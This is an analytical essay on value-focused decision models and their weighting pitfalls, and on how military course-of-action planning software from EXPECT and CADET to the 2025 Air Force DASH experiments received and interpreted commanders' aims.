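Ralph Keeney, an American decision analyst, thinks people usually make decisions backward, listing their options before asking how to judge them. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, he argues for putting "values first", because options matter only as means of getting what people value. He gives the example of air pollution standards, where the people who drew them up usually concentrated on the parts per million of each pollutant. If they had asked the people affected, they would also have heard about health, visibility and jobs.

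Presidents tend to expect options before they commit to an aim, which is the order Keeney warns against. But Keeney accepts that people go back and forth between values and options. A staff could therefore show a president three plans, ask what is wrong with each, write down the objectives behind the complaints, and look for a fourth plan.

Value-focused thinking separates fundamental objectives, which people want for their own sake, from means objectives, which people want because they help achieve the fundamental ones. JPT's *Asset Management*, an article for petroleum engineers, applies this to a pipeline. Reducing accidents is a means to saving lives and avoiding environmental damage, so a company that scores accidents as well as deaths counts the same harm twice. A staff that scores both "launchers destroyed" and "allied cities safe from missiles" makes the same mistake, and its program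 will give bombing launchers more weight than the staff intended.

Keeney's 1992 book, *Value-Focused Thinking*, pairs fundamental objectives with a decision context, meaning the range of options under consideration. An objective that is fundamental for an air commander choosing targets can therefore be only a means for a president choosing whether to fight.

### The additive model

The usual value model is a weighted sum:

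$$V(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, v_i(x_i), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

Here $x$ is an outcome and $x_i$ is its result on objective $i$, measured in natural units such as missiles or deaths. The function $v_i$ converts that result into a score from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best. The weight $w_i$ sets how much the objective counts.

The function $v_i$ can be a curve. *An Operational Analysis for Air Force 2025* (Jackson, Jones and Lehmkuhl, 1996) describes curves that flatten once performance is good enough, curves that steepen after a threshold, and S-shaped curves that do both. If an enemy with 600 missiles needs only 50 to devastate a capital, destroying the last 50 may be worth far more than destroying the first 500.

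To set the weights, analysts ask the leader to imagine an outcome at the worst level on every objective, then pick the objective he or she would most like to move to its best level. That move, called a swing, gets 100 points, and the leader rates the other swings against it. Suppose eliminating the missiles gets 100 points, while keeping the coalition together and keeping losses low get 33 each. Dividing each score by the total gives weights of about 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

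Asking only which objective is most important gives worse answers, because it ignores how much the plans differ on each objective. If the worst plan would lose three more people than the best one and leave 400 more missiles intact, it might be right to give missiles the larger weight in this decision, even though almost anyone would say that lives matter more.

### Two plans and two sets of weights

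Suppose a staff has scored two plans on these three objectives (the numbers are invented):

| Objective | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles reduced | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Coalition held | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Losses limited | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| **Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2** | **0.72** | **0.60** |
| **Total with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2** | **0.60** | **0.66** |

Plan A ranks higher with the first set of weights and plan B with the second. The staff could agree on every score in the table and still recommend different plans, so choosing the weights is the political judgment.

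If the weight on losses stays at 0.2, the ranking flips when the weight on missiles is about 0.47, which leaves 0.33 for the coalition. The president therefore doesn't have to give exact weights, only to say whether eliminating the missiles is worth more than 1.4 times as much as holding the coalition together. A president might well answer that question, but a staff that had only asked for "priorities" wouldn't have known to ask it.

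### When the scores can be added

Adding scores across objectives makes sense only if the trade-offs a leader would make among some of the objectives don't depend on the levels of the others. With three or more objectives, this condition (along with some technical ones) guarantees that an additive model can rank outcomes correctly.

War aims can easily violate the independence that fixed weights require. A president might accept 200 deaths to destroy half the missiles while allies share the danger, but only 50 after they have left. No fixed weights for missiles and losses can represent that change. Sometimes an analyst can restore independence by finding the objective behind the change, such as public support for the war, and scoring it separately.

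Uncertainty makes the condition stricter. A plan can lead to several outcomes, so the program compares plans by averaging the utilities of their outcomes, weighted by probability. Adding utilities across objectives is correct only if the leader cares about the chances on each objective and not about which results occur together.

A choice between two gambles tests whether an additive model fits a leader's preferences. In an all-or-nothing gamble, there is an even chance that the missiles are gone and the coalition holds, or that both efforts fail. In a one-or-the-other gamble, the even chance is that the missiles are gone but the coalition has collapsed, or that the coalition holds but the missiles remain. Each objective has a 50 percent chance in both gambles, so an additive model scores them equally. But a leader who wants to be certain of at least one success would choose one-or-the-other,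 while one who thinks either success is nearly useless alone would choose all-or-nothing.

For leaders who aren't indifferent, Keeney and the economist Howard Raiffa set out a multiplicative form in 1976:

$$1 + K\,U(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big[\,1 + K\,k_i\,u_i(x_i)\,\big]$$

Here $u_i$ scores objective $i$ from 0 to 1, and $k_i$ is the utility of an outcome that is best on objective $i$ and worst on everything else. The constant $K$ makes the total equal 1 when every objective is at its best. If the $k_i$ add up to 1, $K$ is zero and the formula reduces to the additive one. The multiplicative form still requires that the leader's attitude toward gambles on some objectives not depend on the fixed levels of the others.

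With only two objectives, it becomes

$$U = k_1 u_1 + k_2 u_2 + K k_1 k_2\, u_1 u_2$$

Suppose the leader values either success alone at only 0.2. Then $K$ is 15, and the last term adds 0.6 when both efforts succeed. The all-or-nothing gamble scores 0.5 and the one-or-the-other gamble scores 0.2. Analysts could avoid the multiplicative form by taking logarithms and redrawing the curves for each objective if outcomes were certain, but the outcomes of war plans never are.

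### Foundations 2025

In 1995 the Air Force's chief of staff asked the service's university which technologies would let the United States dominate air and space thirty years later. *Foundations 2025* (Parnell and colleagues, 1998) reports that over 200 military experts worked on the resulting study. They proposed 43 systems, from uncrewed combat aircraft to swarms of tiny attack robots, and analysts built an additive value model to compare them.

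Jackson and colleagues describe how the analysts looked for an existing official document to supply the model's structure. The president's National Security Strategy offered no definite characteristics to score, and the tasks in the National Military Strategy overlapped too much. Another framework listed deterring weapons of mass destruction separately from countering their proliferation, which would have counted some work twice. Other candidates covered only the next few years or followed the service's existing bureaucratic divisions. The search is useful evidence about strategic guidance, because the analysts wanted to turn such guidance into a formula and had a year to do so, but couldn't find one suitable document.

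They built the model from the bottom up instead. Teams of officers suggested 109 tasks, which the analysts grouped and regrouped. One branch of the result looked like this, with weights for a future in which rich and poor societies are in conflict:

| Level | Number in the model | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 1 | Achieve air and space dominance | 1.00 |
| Function | 3 | Power | 0.28 |
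| Task | 8 | Engage | 0.54 |
| Subtask | 29 | Engage on the surface | 0.35 |
| Quality | 134 | Precision | 0.18 |

Multiplying the weights down the branch gives 0.0095, so precision against surface targets accounts for just under 1 percent of the total score. A weapon that lands within a meter of its target scores 100 on precision, and one that lands 10 to 100 meters away scores 50. Raising that score from 50 to 100 adds about half a point to a system's overall score out of 100.

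The raters didn't see the curves when they estimated each system's performance, which made it harder for them to push a favorite past a threshold. The analysts also tried two sets of weights in each of six imagined futures. One set was an average of weights from the student officers who wrote the proposals, and the other came from the team that had invented the futures. That team gave "reach", the ability to move and supply forces, a weight of 0.35 in a world where commitments overwhelm the United States and 0.10 in a world of great technological power and social isolation.

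The ranking changed surprisingly little. All of the top 11 systems under the students' weights were in the top 14 under the other set. The model is more of a concern than the weights, because Jackson and colleagues point out that adding scores tends to favor systems with many abilities over specialized ones. A self-repairing airbase run largely by robots came near the top, although most of its abilities reached only 500 nautical miles. Because range was a single quality and the base did well on so many others, giving it global range would have raised its score only slightly, even though the added range would matter a great deal to a commander whose enemy was 2,000 miles away.

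The study also left out cost and risk. The Pentagon still hasn't solved that problem, according to *From Platform Costs to Campaign Effects* (Schuh, 2026). Schuh, an Air Force major, writes that the department compares the purchase prices of aircraft and other equipment but has no consistent way to compare what they contribute to a campaign.

A president would see the model's top objective, dominating air and space, as a means. The model can compare ways to achieve that dominance, but it does not include its purpose.

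### Choosing which bases to close

The Army used a value model for a decision with much more immediate consequences in 2005, when the Pentagon was choosing which bases to close. The Department of the Army (2005) scored 97 facilities on 40 attributes and ranked them by "military value".

The ranking alone couldn't determine which bases to keep. If the Army needs one deep-water port, the port has to stay even if it scores below a tenth training range that nobody needs. So another model selected a portfolio of bases that would meet the Army's requirements, which included some low-ranked bases and left out some higher-ranked ones. A further model looked for the set of closures and moves that gained the most value within a budget. Separating scoring from selection suits war plans too, because the ten highest-scoring operations may include three that need the same ships.

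The political guidance was unusually explicit, because the Pentagon had to judge bases by published criteria, one of which Congress had amended to cover the ability to expand in an emergency. The Army calculated what share of the total weight each military criterion received, so an outsider could check whether the model reflected the criteria. But Congress hadn't supplied the weights, and the Army balanced the results with "military judgment", which is harder for an outsider to check.

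Ewing, Tarantino and Parnell (2006), in *Use of Decision Analysis in the Army Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC)*, report that the independent closure commission accepted 95 percent of the Army's recommendations. The Army expected to save $1.5 billion a year. The acceptance rate shows that the Army could defend its choices, which matters because closures anger members of Congress, but it doesn't show that the weights in the value model were right.

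The Army judged that the model's scores would be useless for its more than 4,000 reserve facilities. Most lacked the training land that raised a site's score, so nearly all would have scored low and about the same. The Army assessed these sites in another way. GAO's *Army Brigade Combat Team Inactivations Informed by Analyses* describes how the Army used the military value model again when deciding where to disband 10 combat brigades.

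### From homeland security to an enemy's aims

Keeney and von Winterfeldt (2011), in *A Value Model for Evaluating Homeland Security Decisions*, moved closer to political aims. They built a model for spending on protection against terrorism from four parts: a set of objectives, a metric for each, a utility function, and the trade-offs between objectives. They drew on published work, a survey and their own experience with such models. The 2017 version (Keeney and von Winterfeldt, 2017) opens with guidance from Michael Chertoff, then secretary of homeland security, who wanted his department to rank the risks and spend its resources cost-effectively. The term "cost-effectively" does not specify which effects count, and the model is an attempt to specify them.

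These models score forces, bases and programs, which, unlike war aims, don't involve an enemy who fights back. Keeney (2007), in *Modeling Values for Anti‐Terrorism Analysis*, partly addresses this by outlining value models for terrorist organizations as well as for the Department of Homeland Security. A planner who knows what an enemy values can estimate how it will respond, which Lykke's formula leaves out, but the enemy has good reason to hide how much weight it gives each objective.

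Applying the method to a war would mean scoring the situations that might follow it, such as an intact regime without missiles or a new government with a civil war. The mathematics allows this, but it would be difficult to get weights that a president would accept as his or her own. The Air Force could average the opinions of student officers because the result was advice about research.

### Five deaths per missile

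The weights in a value model imply trade-offs even for losses that seem impossible to trade for anything. Suppose one scale runs linearly from no missiles destroyed to all 600, and another runs linearly from 1,000 deaths to none. With weights of 0.6 and 0.2, each missile destroyed adds 0.001 to the score and each death subtracts 0.0002. Destroying one missile therefore counts as much as preventing five deaths, a trade-off few leaders would endorse in writing.

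Keeney, in *Countering Terrorism*, replies that when values conflict, people decide how much of each to have rather than choosing one over another. A president who orders a raid has accepted some risk to the crews for some military gain, with or without a formula. The formula only makes the rate of exchange visible, and a rate that looks appalling is a good reason to change the weights or reject the plan.

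This argument is persuasive about risks to soldiers but not about acts that a government rules out altogether. A president who refuses to let troops execute prisoners would refuse even if the executions somehow saved more lives. The refusal therefore belongs in the specification as a hard constraint rather than as a very high weight on prisoners' lives.

A constraint on an outcome is harder to write than one on an act. The constraint "No plan may lead to nuclear war" could exclude every plan against a nuclear-armed enemy, including doing nothing. As with the risk-free harbor at Oxelösund, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is again a trade-off.

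### Leaders who won't give weights

Leaders have reasons to avoid stating their priorities, and they may not know all their objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite research finding that firms often use too few criteria when judging strategic options, and make better decisions when they use more.

Analysts can work with much less than a full set of weights. In *A Case Study In SISMAUT Using BRAC 2005 Military Value Analysis*, Carlson and Scherer (2006) tested a spreadsheet tool on the Army's base-closure data. Its method accepts imprecise preferences and uses simulation, so it spares leaders what Carlson and Scherer call "cognitive gymnastics".

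In the two-plan example, suppose the weight on losses is 0.2 and the president says only that the missiles matter at least as much as the coalition. The weight on missiles then lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and plan A wins over five-sixths of that range. This doesn't mean there is an 83 percent chance that the president would prefer plan A. A president who values the two equally prefers plan B, and might express that by saying "at least as much". The program should report that the statement doesn't settle the choice and ask whether the ratio of the missiles' weight to the coalition's is above or below 1.4.

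### Officials who disagree

A government may have no single set of preferences. Suppose one adviser ranks air raids first, invasion second and a negotiated deal third. A second adviser prefers invasion, then a deal, then raids, and a third prefers a deal, then raids, then invasion. A majority favors raids over invasion, invasion over a deal, and a deal over raids, so the group has no favorite.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the voting rule can't fully solve this. With three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can meet four modest conditions: it must work for any set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options without regard to how people rank a third, and not let one person always decide.

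Value models avoid Arrow's result by using the strength of people's preferences as well as their order. But this requires comparing one person's scale with another's, and the usual shortcut, averaging the weights, can favour a plan that most advisers oppose. Suppose two advisers hold the weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, under which plan B wins, and a third holds 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The averages are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, under which plan A wins by 0.66 to 0.63. Averaging also gives advisers who understand the arithmetic a reason to exaggerate their weights.

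Within one government, the constitution largely avoids Arrow's problem by deliberately dropping his condition that no one person dictates the outcome. The president decides, and the advisers' weights are only advice. An alliance that works by consensus has no one with that authority. A program could still help its members by showing which plans score better than doing nothing under every member's weights, without assuming that the members share one set.

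### Redrawing a scale

A weight has no meaning apart from the range of outcomes it covers. Suppose the staff notices that no plan scores below 0.5 or above 0.9 on missiles, and redraws that scale so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1. The plans haven't changed, and neither has the president, who still holds the weights under which plan B won:

| Scale and weights | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
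| Original scale, weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| New scale, same weights | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| New scale, corrected weights 0.21, 0.53, 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The middle row reverses the decision by accident. The full range of the new missile scale covers only 0.4 of the old one, so the staff has to reduce its weight before rescaling all three weights to add up to 1. Ewing, Tarantino and Parnell addressed this danger in the base-closure model by setting each weight according to both the attribute's importance and how much it varies among the options.

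The same thing can happen gradually in a war. If the enemy fires most of its missiles in the first month, the difference between the best and worst remaining plans shrinks from hundreds of missiles to dozens. A program that rescales to fit the remaining options but keeps the old weight will still sacrifice the coalition, for a much smaller gain. The specification should store each weight with the range the president had in mind, so that the program can correct the weight when the scale changes and request a new one when an outcome falls outside that range.

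## Programs that generate courses of action

A value model can only rank plans that already exist. Since the early 1990s, the U.S. armed forces have also funded programs that draw up plans or fill in most of the detail. These programs differ in the aim they were given, how it was expressed, how they searched for a plan, and how people judged the result.

| System | Aim it received | Form of the input | Search | Basis for judging it |
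|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-Plan2 and EXPECT, evacuation planners (1994) | Evacuate civilians | A task with targets and limits | One program writes plans, the other grades them | Five logistics factors |
| EXPECT's plan critic (late 1990s) | Whatever the officer's plan stated | A finished plan | None, since it only checks | Share of experts' criteria covered |
| FOX-GA, a brigade planning aid (1998) | Attack an enemy battalion | Routes, units and six enemy plans | Genetic algorithm | Simulated battles and officers' reactions |
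| CADET, a battle planner (about 2000) | Carry out the commander's concept | 2 to 20 tasks | Expands each task and adds enemy reactions | Speed and officers' grades |
| Swedish battalion planner (2025) | Lose little combat value and destroy a lot of the enemy's | Platoons and possible positions | Ranked search and genetic algorithm | Simulated losses |
| U.S. Air Force experiments (2025) | Solve a tactical problem | A briefing that included commander's intent | Varied by company | Speed and share of valid options |

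### Planning an evacuation

DARPA and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory ran an initiative in the early 1990s to bring planning software into military headquarters. One of its test problems was evacuating civilians from a foreign country. In *Domain-Specific Criteria to Direct and Evaluate Planning Systems*, Gil, Hoffman and Tate complained that hurried staffs kept producing the same three plans: a conservative one that used few forces, one that used massive forces, and one that used little force "with the hope that the operation will succeed anyway".

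One proposal was to link two programs to produce more varied plans. O-Plan2, from the University of Edinburgh, would generate the plans, and EXPECT, from the University of Southern California, would evaluate them and send back advice such as "use a bigger airport".

The grades were supposed to come from a military checklist of 39 factors, 23 of which Gil and colleagues considered relevant to most evacuations. Several were political, including whether the American people would support the operation, whether allies backed it, and whether the criteria for ending it were well defined. But "national/regional interests and objectives" and "world reaction" were among the 16 factors that planners normally set aside.

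EXPECT estimated five factors: airports, seaports, support personnel, the date by which the forces could arrive, and how spread out the locations were. It then gave each plan pluses and minuses. In the sample scenario, the likely winner was a plan to land forces at two cities instead of one or three. An evacuation that angered the host government would get the same marks as one it welcomed if both used the same ports and troops. The paper covered only the logistics staff's work, so other staff sections could have raised the host government's reaction, but EXPECT's advice to O-Plan2 would not have included it.

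### Criticizing an officer's plan

In the late 1990s, DARPA's High Performance Knowledge Bases program challenged research teams to build software that could find faults in an Army course of action. The team that later built Disciple-COG entered one such system. Blythe and Gil describe another, which they built on EXPECT, in *A Problem-Solving Method for Plan Evaluation and Critiquing*.

An officer wrote the plan and the program checked it for general faults, such as a task with no stated purpose or a unit working outside its assigned area. Interviews with military experts had produced 62 criteria for judging such plans, and Blythe and Gil's framework could express 44 of them. Nearly half of the 44 only checked whether a statement in the plan was complete. Of the 18 the framework couldn't express, 11 concerned the enemy, including the use of deception, and 5 required reasoning about space.

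The critic could therefore detect that a feint had no stated purpose, but not that the enemy would see through it. It could also check whether a plan achieved its objectives, but it took those objectives from the input. The figure of 44 measures what the framework could express, not how often its criticisms were right.

### FOX-GA

FOX-GA produced the plans itself. Hayes and Schlabach explain in *FOX-GA* that the mission had already been "handed down from above" and that the staff had identified the enemy's likely plans. In 1998 the program handled only one scenario, in which a mechanized brigade attacked an enemy battalion.

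The program coded each plan as a string of 36 ones and zeros. The string recorded choices such as which battalions took which route and how to use the reserve, and it allowed about 45 billion valid plans. A genetic algorithm searched them by imitating evolution:

1. The program generates a first population of plans at random.
2. It pairs them up and swaps parts of their strings to make new plans, occasionally flipping a digit.
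3. It fights each new plan against six scripted enemy plans in a simple simulation.
4. It keeps the plans with the best average scores and repeats the process, ideally for 200 to 300 generations.

Without intervention, a genetic algorithm tends to produce many copies of one good plan. Officers wanted real alternatives, so Hayes and Schlabach made the program favor plans that arranged the battalions differently. It tested 50 plans a second, while a staff needed 10 to 15 minutes to play one plan against one enemy plan by hand. The user received the best 10 to 20 plans and chose a few to develop.

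### What the score rewards

FOX-GA's score depends on the friendly strength left after each battle, the enemy strength left, and the ground gained or lost. The user picks one of two versions. The enemy-oriented version rewards a fall in the ratio of enemy to friendly forces, and the terrain-oriented version also rewards captured ground. Hayes and Schlabach describe these rules in words, and a simple formula that fits the description is

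$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6}\left[\left(1 - \frac{E_j}{F_j}\right) + b\,T_j\right]$$

Here $F_j$ and $E_j$ are the fractions of friendly and enemy strength left after the battle against enemy plan $j$, and $T_j$ is the share of the contested ground captured, which is negative if the brigade loses ground. The switch $b$ is 0 in the enemy-oriented version and 1 in the terrain-oriented one.

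Suppose two plans each get the same result in all six battles (the numbers are invented):

| | Wear the enemy down | Push for the far objective |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly strength left | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Enemy strength left | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Ground captured | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| **Enemy-oriented score** | **0.50** | **0.20** |
| **Terrain-oriented score** | **0.70** | **1.10** |

The user's choice of version decides which plan comes out best, so the user is effectively stating what the attack is for. The enemy-oriented version is right if the higher headquarters wants the enemy battalion too weak to interfere elsewhere, while the terrain-oriented version is right if headquarters needs the ground so that another brigade can pass through.

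Averaging the scores is also a choice, and it can favor a risky plan. Suppose one plan scores 0.35 against every enemy plan, while another scores 0.60 against five of them and −0.60 against the sixth. The second ranks higher, with an average of 0.40, even though it fails disastrously against one of the six enemy plans. Hayes and Schlabach use the average to favor robust plans, but it is only a loose measure of robustness. It also treats the six enemy plans as equally likely.

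Time barely affects the score. The simulation ends when the fighting stops or after 20 steps, and a victory at step 5 scores no better than the same victory at step 19. That difference would matter a great deal to a government facing a ceasefire deadline.

Other quantities are missing altogether, including civilian deaths, damage to towns, the consent of the country where the battle takes place, and the enemy government's willingness to negotiate afterward. Two plans with the same military results tie, even if one route runs through a crowded town and the other goes around it. If the route through the town saves a few vehicles, that plan ranks higher. An officer could reject it, but the program shows only 10 to 20 plans out of thousands, so the officer might never see the plan that spared the town.

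A later system, described in *Computational military tactical planning system* (2002), lets the commander enter preferences among battle outcomes and turns them into the fitness value its genetic algorithm uses to score courses of action. This is close to a value model, and it could in principle include damage to towns. But a combat simulation produces the outcomes, so the commander's preferences can affect the search only if they concern something the simulation tracks.

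### CADET

The Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET) started from a plan a commander had already sketched. The Army and DARPA funded it from the mid-1990s. *Toward Practical Knowledge-Based Tools for Battle Planning and Scheduling* (Kott, Ground and colleagues, 2002) presented it to artificial intelligence researchers, and *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) gives the fullest account.

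CADET's input was a digital version of the sketch and written statement that Army staffs already used. It listed the units, the usable terrain, 2 to 20 main activities and any rules about their order. An activity could be "seize objective Sword", with a list of battalions that might do it. In about 20 seconds on a laptop, CADET broke these activities into as many as 500 smaller ones, assigned units and routes to them, and estimated fuel, ammunition and losses.

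CADET also planned for the enemy's response. When one friendly unit passes through another's lines, for example, both are exposed to artillery. If the enemy had guns in range, the program added an enemy barrage to the plan, then added friendly tasks to locate the guns and fire back. It stopped after this third step because the developers found that a fourth added detail without making the plan more useful.

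CADET passes the test of whether a "why" field, the stated purpose of an activity, can change the plan, at least for tactical purposes. A unit that meets the enemy while advancing to seize an objective gets different tasks from one advancing as a feint.

When CADET reached an impossible step, it finished the plan anyway and highlighted the problem. Kott and colleagues had found that officers often knew a way around it, or would accept the risk to achieve the objective. Many of the problems showed that the commander's original concept needed to change, and the program had no authority to change it.

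### Officers grade the plans

To compare CADET with human staffs, Kott and colleagues took five brigade attacks from past Army exercises and the handwritten schedules the staffs had produced. CADET made its own schedule for each attack, and a retired officer changed 2 or 3 percent of the entries. The researchers then made two versions of every schedule, one that looked typed by a machine and one that looked human, with spelling mistakes.

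Nine judges, most of them serving Army or Marine officers, each graded four schedules without knowing where they came from. A grade of 5 meant the typical quality of current Army work.

| | CADET with an editor | Human staff |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade out of 10 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Time per plan | About 0.4 person-hours | About 16 person-hours |

The times differ by a factor of 40. The difference would be somewhat smaller if the researchers had counted the time to enter the sketch, which they left out because they expected future headquarters to receive it digitally. The human time is an estimate by people who had seen similar exercises, since nobody had recorded the hours.

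The disguises were a sensible precaution, but the grades vary too much to show that the plans were equally good. Their standard deviation was about 2 points. If the judges' 36 gradings split evenly between CADET and the staffs, the margin of error on the difference in average grades is about 1.3 points either way, so CADET's plans could have been a point worse without a detectable difference. Some judges also disliked the most detailed schedules, apparently because they assumed that staff officers had wasted hours on them.

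Another experiment tested CADET in a mock command post. Rasch, Kott and Forbus (2002), in *AI on the Battlefield*, had eight officers work in two groups of four, one with the software and one without, then swap the next day for a new scenario. The researchers reported large potential time savings and no sign that the software stifled creativity, but did not claim statistical significance because there were so few trials.

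Their software had separate tools for the sketch and the written statement, partly because a drawing of arrows doesn't show an operation's purpose. The statement tool produced sentences in which a task force attacks one battalion "in order to prevent" it and another from going on the offensive. The officers supplied that purpose after receiving a plan and a briefing from a simulated higher headquarters.

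### Deep Green and later designs

DARPA's Deep Green program, which began in the late 2000s, aimed to support continuous planning during battle. A commander would sketch options for the friendly side, and a simulation would combine them with possible enemy actions to produce a tree of futures. Another component would compare incoming reports with the tree, estimate which futures were becoming more likely, and warn the commander of an upcoming decision. This could catch a failing plan early. But the simulation built the tree from the commander's sketches, and a future could be likely and militarily favorable without being one the government wanted.

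Recent programs run on faster computers and use newer methods, but their aims are similar. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish program that decides where to place a battalion's platoons. With 16 platoons and 14 possible positions, there are about $2 \times 10^{18}$ arrangements. The program starts with 256 that cover the range of possibilities and improves on the best ones, so for ten platoons it has to simulate only about 4,500.

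In a good arrangement, the defenders lose little "combat value" and the attackers lose a lot. The simulation ignores terrain and weather. The attackers follow fixed routes however the fighting goes, while the defenders can get a new plan after they win an engagement.

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, April 2026) proposes a much broader hybrid. Different kinds of software would map the terrain, estimate where unseen enemy units are, generate plans and test them in simulated combat. A language model would extract the mission from the higher headquarters' order. The system would then rank the plans by probability of success, expected damage and reliability.

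Park and colleagues leave strategy out because it involves diplomacy and politics. They say that reading the mission correctly demands more precision than any other stage, since a mistake there leads to flawed plans. But their example gives the end state as "enemy neutralized within the operational area", which could mean that the enemy is destroyed, has surrendered or has been driven out. They report no test of the system.

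### The Air Force experiments of 2025

The U.S. Air Force compared people and software in three experiments in 2025, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH.

| Experiment | People | Software | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Baseline | Planning about 7 times faster | No more than people made |
| DASH-2 | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Some options unworkable |
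| DASH-3 | About 19 minutes; 48% of options valid | Under a minute; 97% valid for the best tool | No invented facts observed |

In the first test, software helped people handle twice as many problems and find three times as many valid solutions, according to Breaking Defense. In the second, the task was to strike a set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software was about 400 times faster than humans per option. Major General Robert Claude said its mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools.

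Official accounts of the errors were more favorable. The Department of War said the software was as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from one tool from 70 percent to over 90. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A commander can't read some 300 solutions per problem, so the software's ranking would largely determine which ones the commander considered.

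The third experiment produced the most striking figures, which Henley reports for the Air Force in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. They overstate the software's advantage because they compare the best tool with typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports other caveats from Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work. The problems were deliberately unfamiliar, and one participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had also cleaned up the data and translated the written parts of the briefing into a form its software could use.

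That briefing ran to about 20 pages and included the commander's intent. People had therefore done at least part of the translation from prose for the winning tool before timing began. This is a good way to build a planning aid, but it means the 97 percent doesn't measure how well software interprets intent on its own.

Generating options is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for reaching an executable plan. If all 13 took equally long, generating options instantly would save about 8 percent of the total time. The Air Force tested tools for replanning missions and choosing targets at a larger exercise in November, but DefenseScoop's account of it, *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management*, gives no comparable speed or error rates.

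### An intended division of labor

In all of these systems, people fixed the mission before the program started, as the developers intended. Gil and colleagues wanted a clear separation between assigning a task and planning how to do it. Kott and colleagues rejected methods from game theory partly because those methods produce their own strategy, whereas CADET had to follow the commander's. They hoped that leaving the "science of war" to the software would give commanders more time for the "art of war". Park and colleagues also argue on ethical grounds that people should have the final say over decisions about life and death.

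The arrangement is sensible for a brigade, which should not choose war aims. It also makes responsibility clearer, because a named officer approved the concept that the program filled in. But it has led researchers to measure speed, losses in simulation and officers' approval, which they can do without asking whether the plan serves its political purpose.

The "why" test that CADET passes would be a start on checking this. One DASH-3 problem was to protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship. The Air Force could run this problem twice with the same ships, aircraft and threats, but with a different commander's intent each time. The first would be to prevent the ship's capture whatever the consequences, and the second to avoid firing first while the two governments negotiate. A tool that recommended the same air strike both times would have failed, even if the strike was tactically valid.

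## The design movement's case against formal planning

The developers of all these programs assumed that someone could state the mission before planning began. Since the 1990s a loose group of officers and academics, the military design movement, has argued that political problems don't come already defined. In their view, a staff has to define the problem by arguing about what is happening and why it matters, then revise that definition during the operation. If they are right, a finished specification records only what its writers believed before anyone acted.

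### Wicked problems

Much of the movement's vocabulary comes from a debate among civilian planners. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, contrasted "tame" problems, such as solving an equation, with "wicked" ones, such as reducing crime. They gave wicked problems ten properties, four of which bear directly on what a planning program needs:

| Property of a wicked problem | What the program would lack |
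|---|---|
| It has no definitive formulation | A settled list of relevant facts, actions and goals |
| It has no stopping rule | A point at which the work is finished |
| Its solutions are better or worse, not true or false | A goal test that everyone accepts |
| It has no immediate or final test of a solution | A last state in which to score the plan |

Poverty was one of their examples. If poverty means low income, the remedy might be cash. If it comes from a lack of skills, the remedy might be schools, and if it comes from a weak economy, the remedy might be different again. Explaining the problem partly determines the solution, so nobody can specify the problem first and work out the solution later.

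Planners stop work on such problems because they run out of time, money or patience. A government that adopts a rule such as "hand over after 24 quiet months" is likewise imposing a stopping point that the problem doesn't supply. There is also no final test of a policy, because its consequences continue for years and a late consequence can outweigh all the earlier ones.

Rittel and Webber also thought that in a society whose members want different things, it makes no sense to speak of an optimal solution without severe qualifications. They were writing about domestic policy, and war adds the difficulty of an enemy who is trying to make the plan fail.

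Many military problems are tame, including most of those in the Air Force's software trials. Advocates of design accept this. Small Wars Journal's *An Application of Theory* grants that analytical methods work "remarkably well in many complicated security environments" and objects only to using them for everything.

### Systemic Operational Design

Shimon Naveh, an Israeli brigadier general with a doctorate in war studies, turned ideas like these into a method for headquarters staffs. *Systemic Operational Design* (Przybyło, 2023) dates the institute he and his colleagues ran for the Israeli military to 1994. Naveh and his colleagues thought Israeli officers were excellent at winning battles but had little idea how battles added up to a campaign. They drew on sources including systems theory, Soviet military thought, architecture and French postmodern philosophy.

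The institute compared a campaign to a building. The political leader is the sponsor, whose directives are often ambiguous. The senior commander is the architect, who works out, with the sponsor's help, what to build. Tactical commanders are the artisans, who use mostly familiar tools. Few people who commission a house could write its specification before meeting an architect, and Naveh thought the same was true of heads of government who commission a campaign.

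The method, Systemic Operational Design, consists of seven structured discussions, or "discourses". Davison (2006), in *Systemic Operational Design (SOD)*, described them from Naveh's own slides while studying at the U.S. Army's School of Advanced Military Studies:

| Discourse | What the staff tried to work out |
|---|---|
| System framing | What has changed that the old plan can't explain, and where events are heading compared with what leaders want |
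| Rival as rationale | How the opponent's culture, economy, politics, command and supplies fit together, and how they would recover from a shock |
| Command as rationale | Whether the force's own command structure can notice change and learn from it |
| Logistics as rationale | What supplies and transport this campaign needs that the existing system can't provide |
| Operation framing | Where and when forces should act, and how they should be placed at the end |
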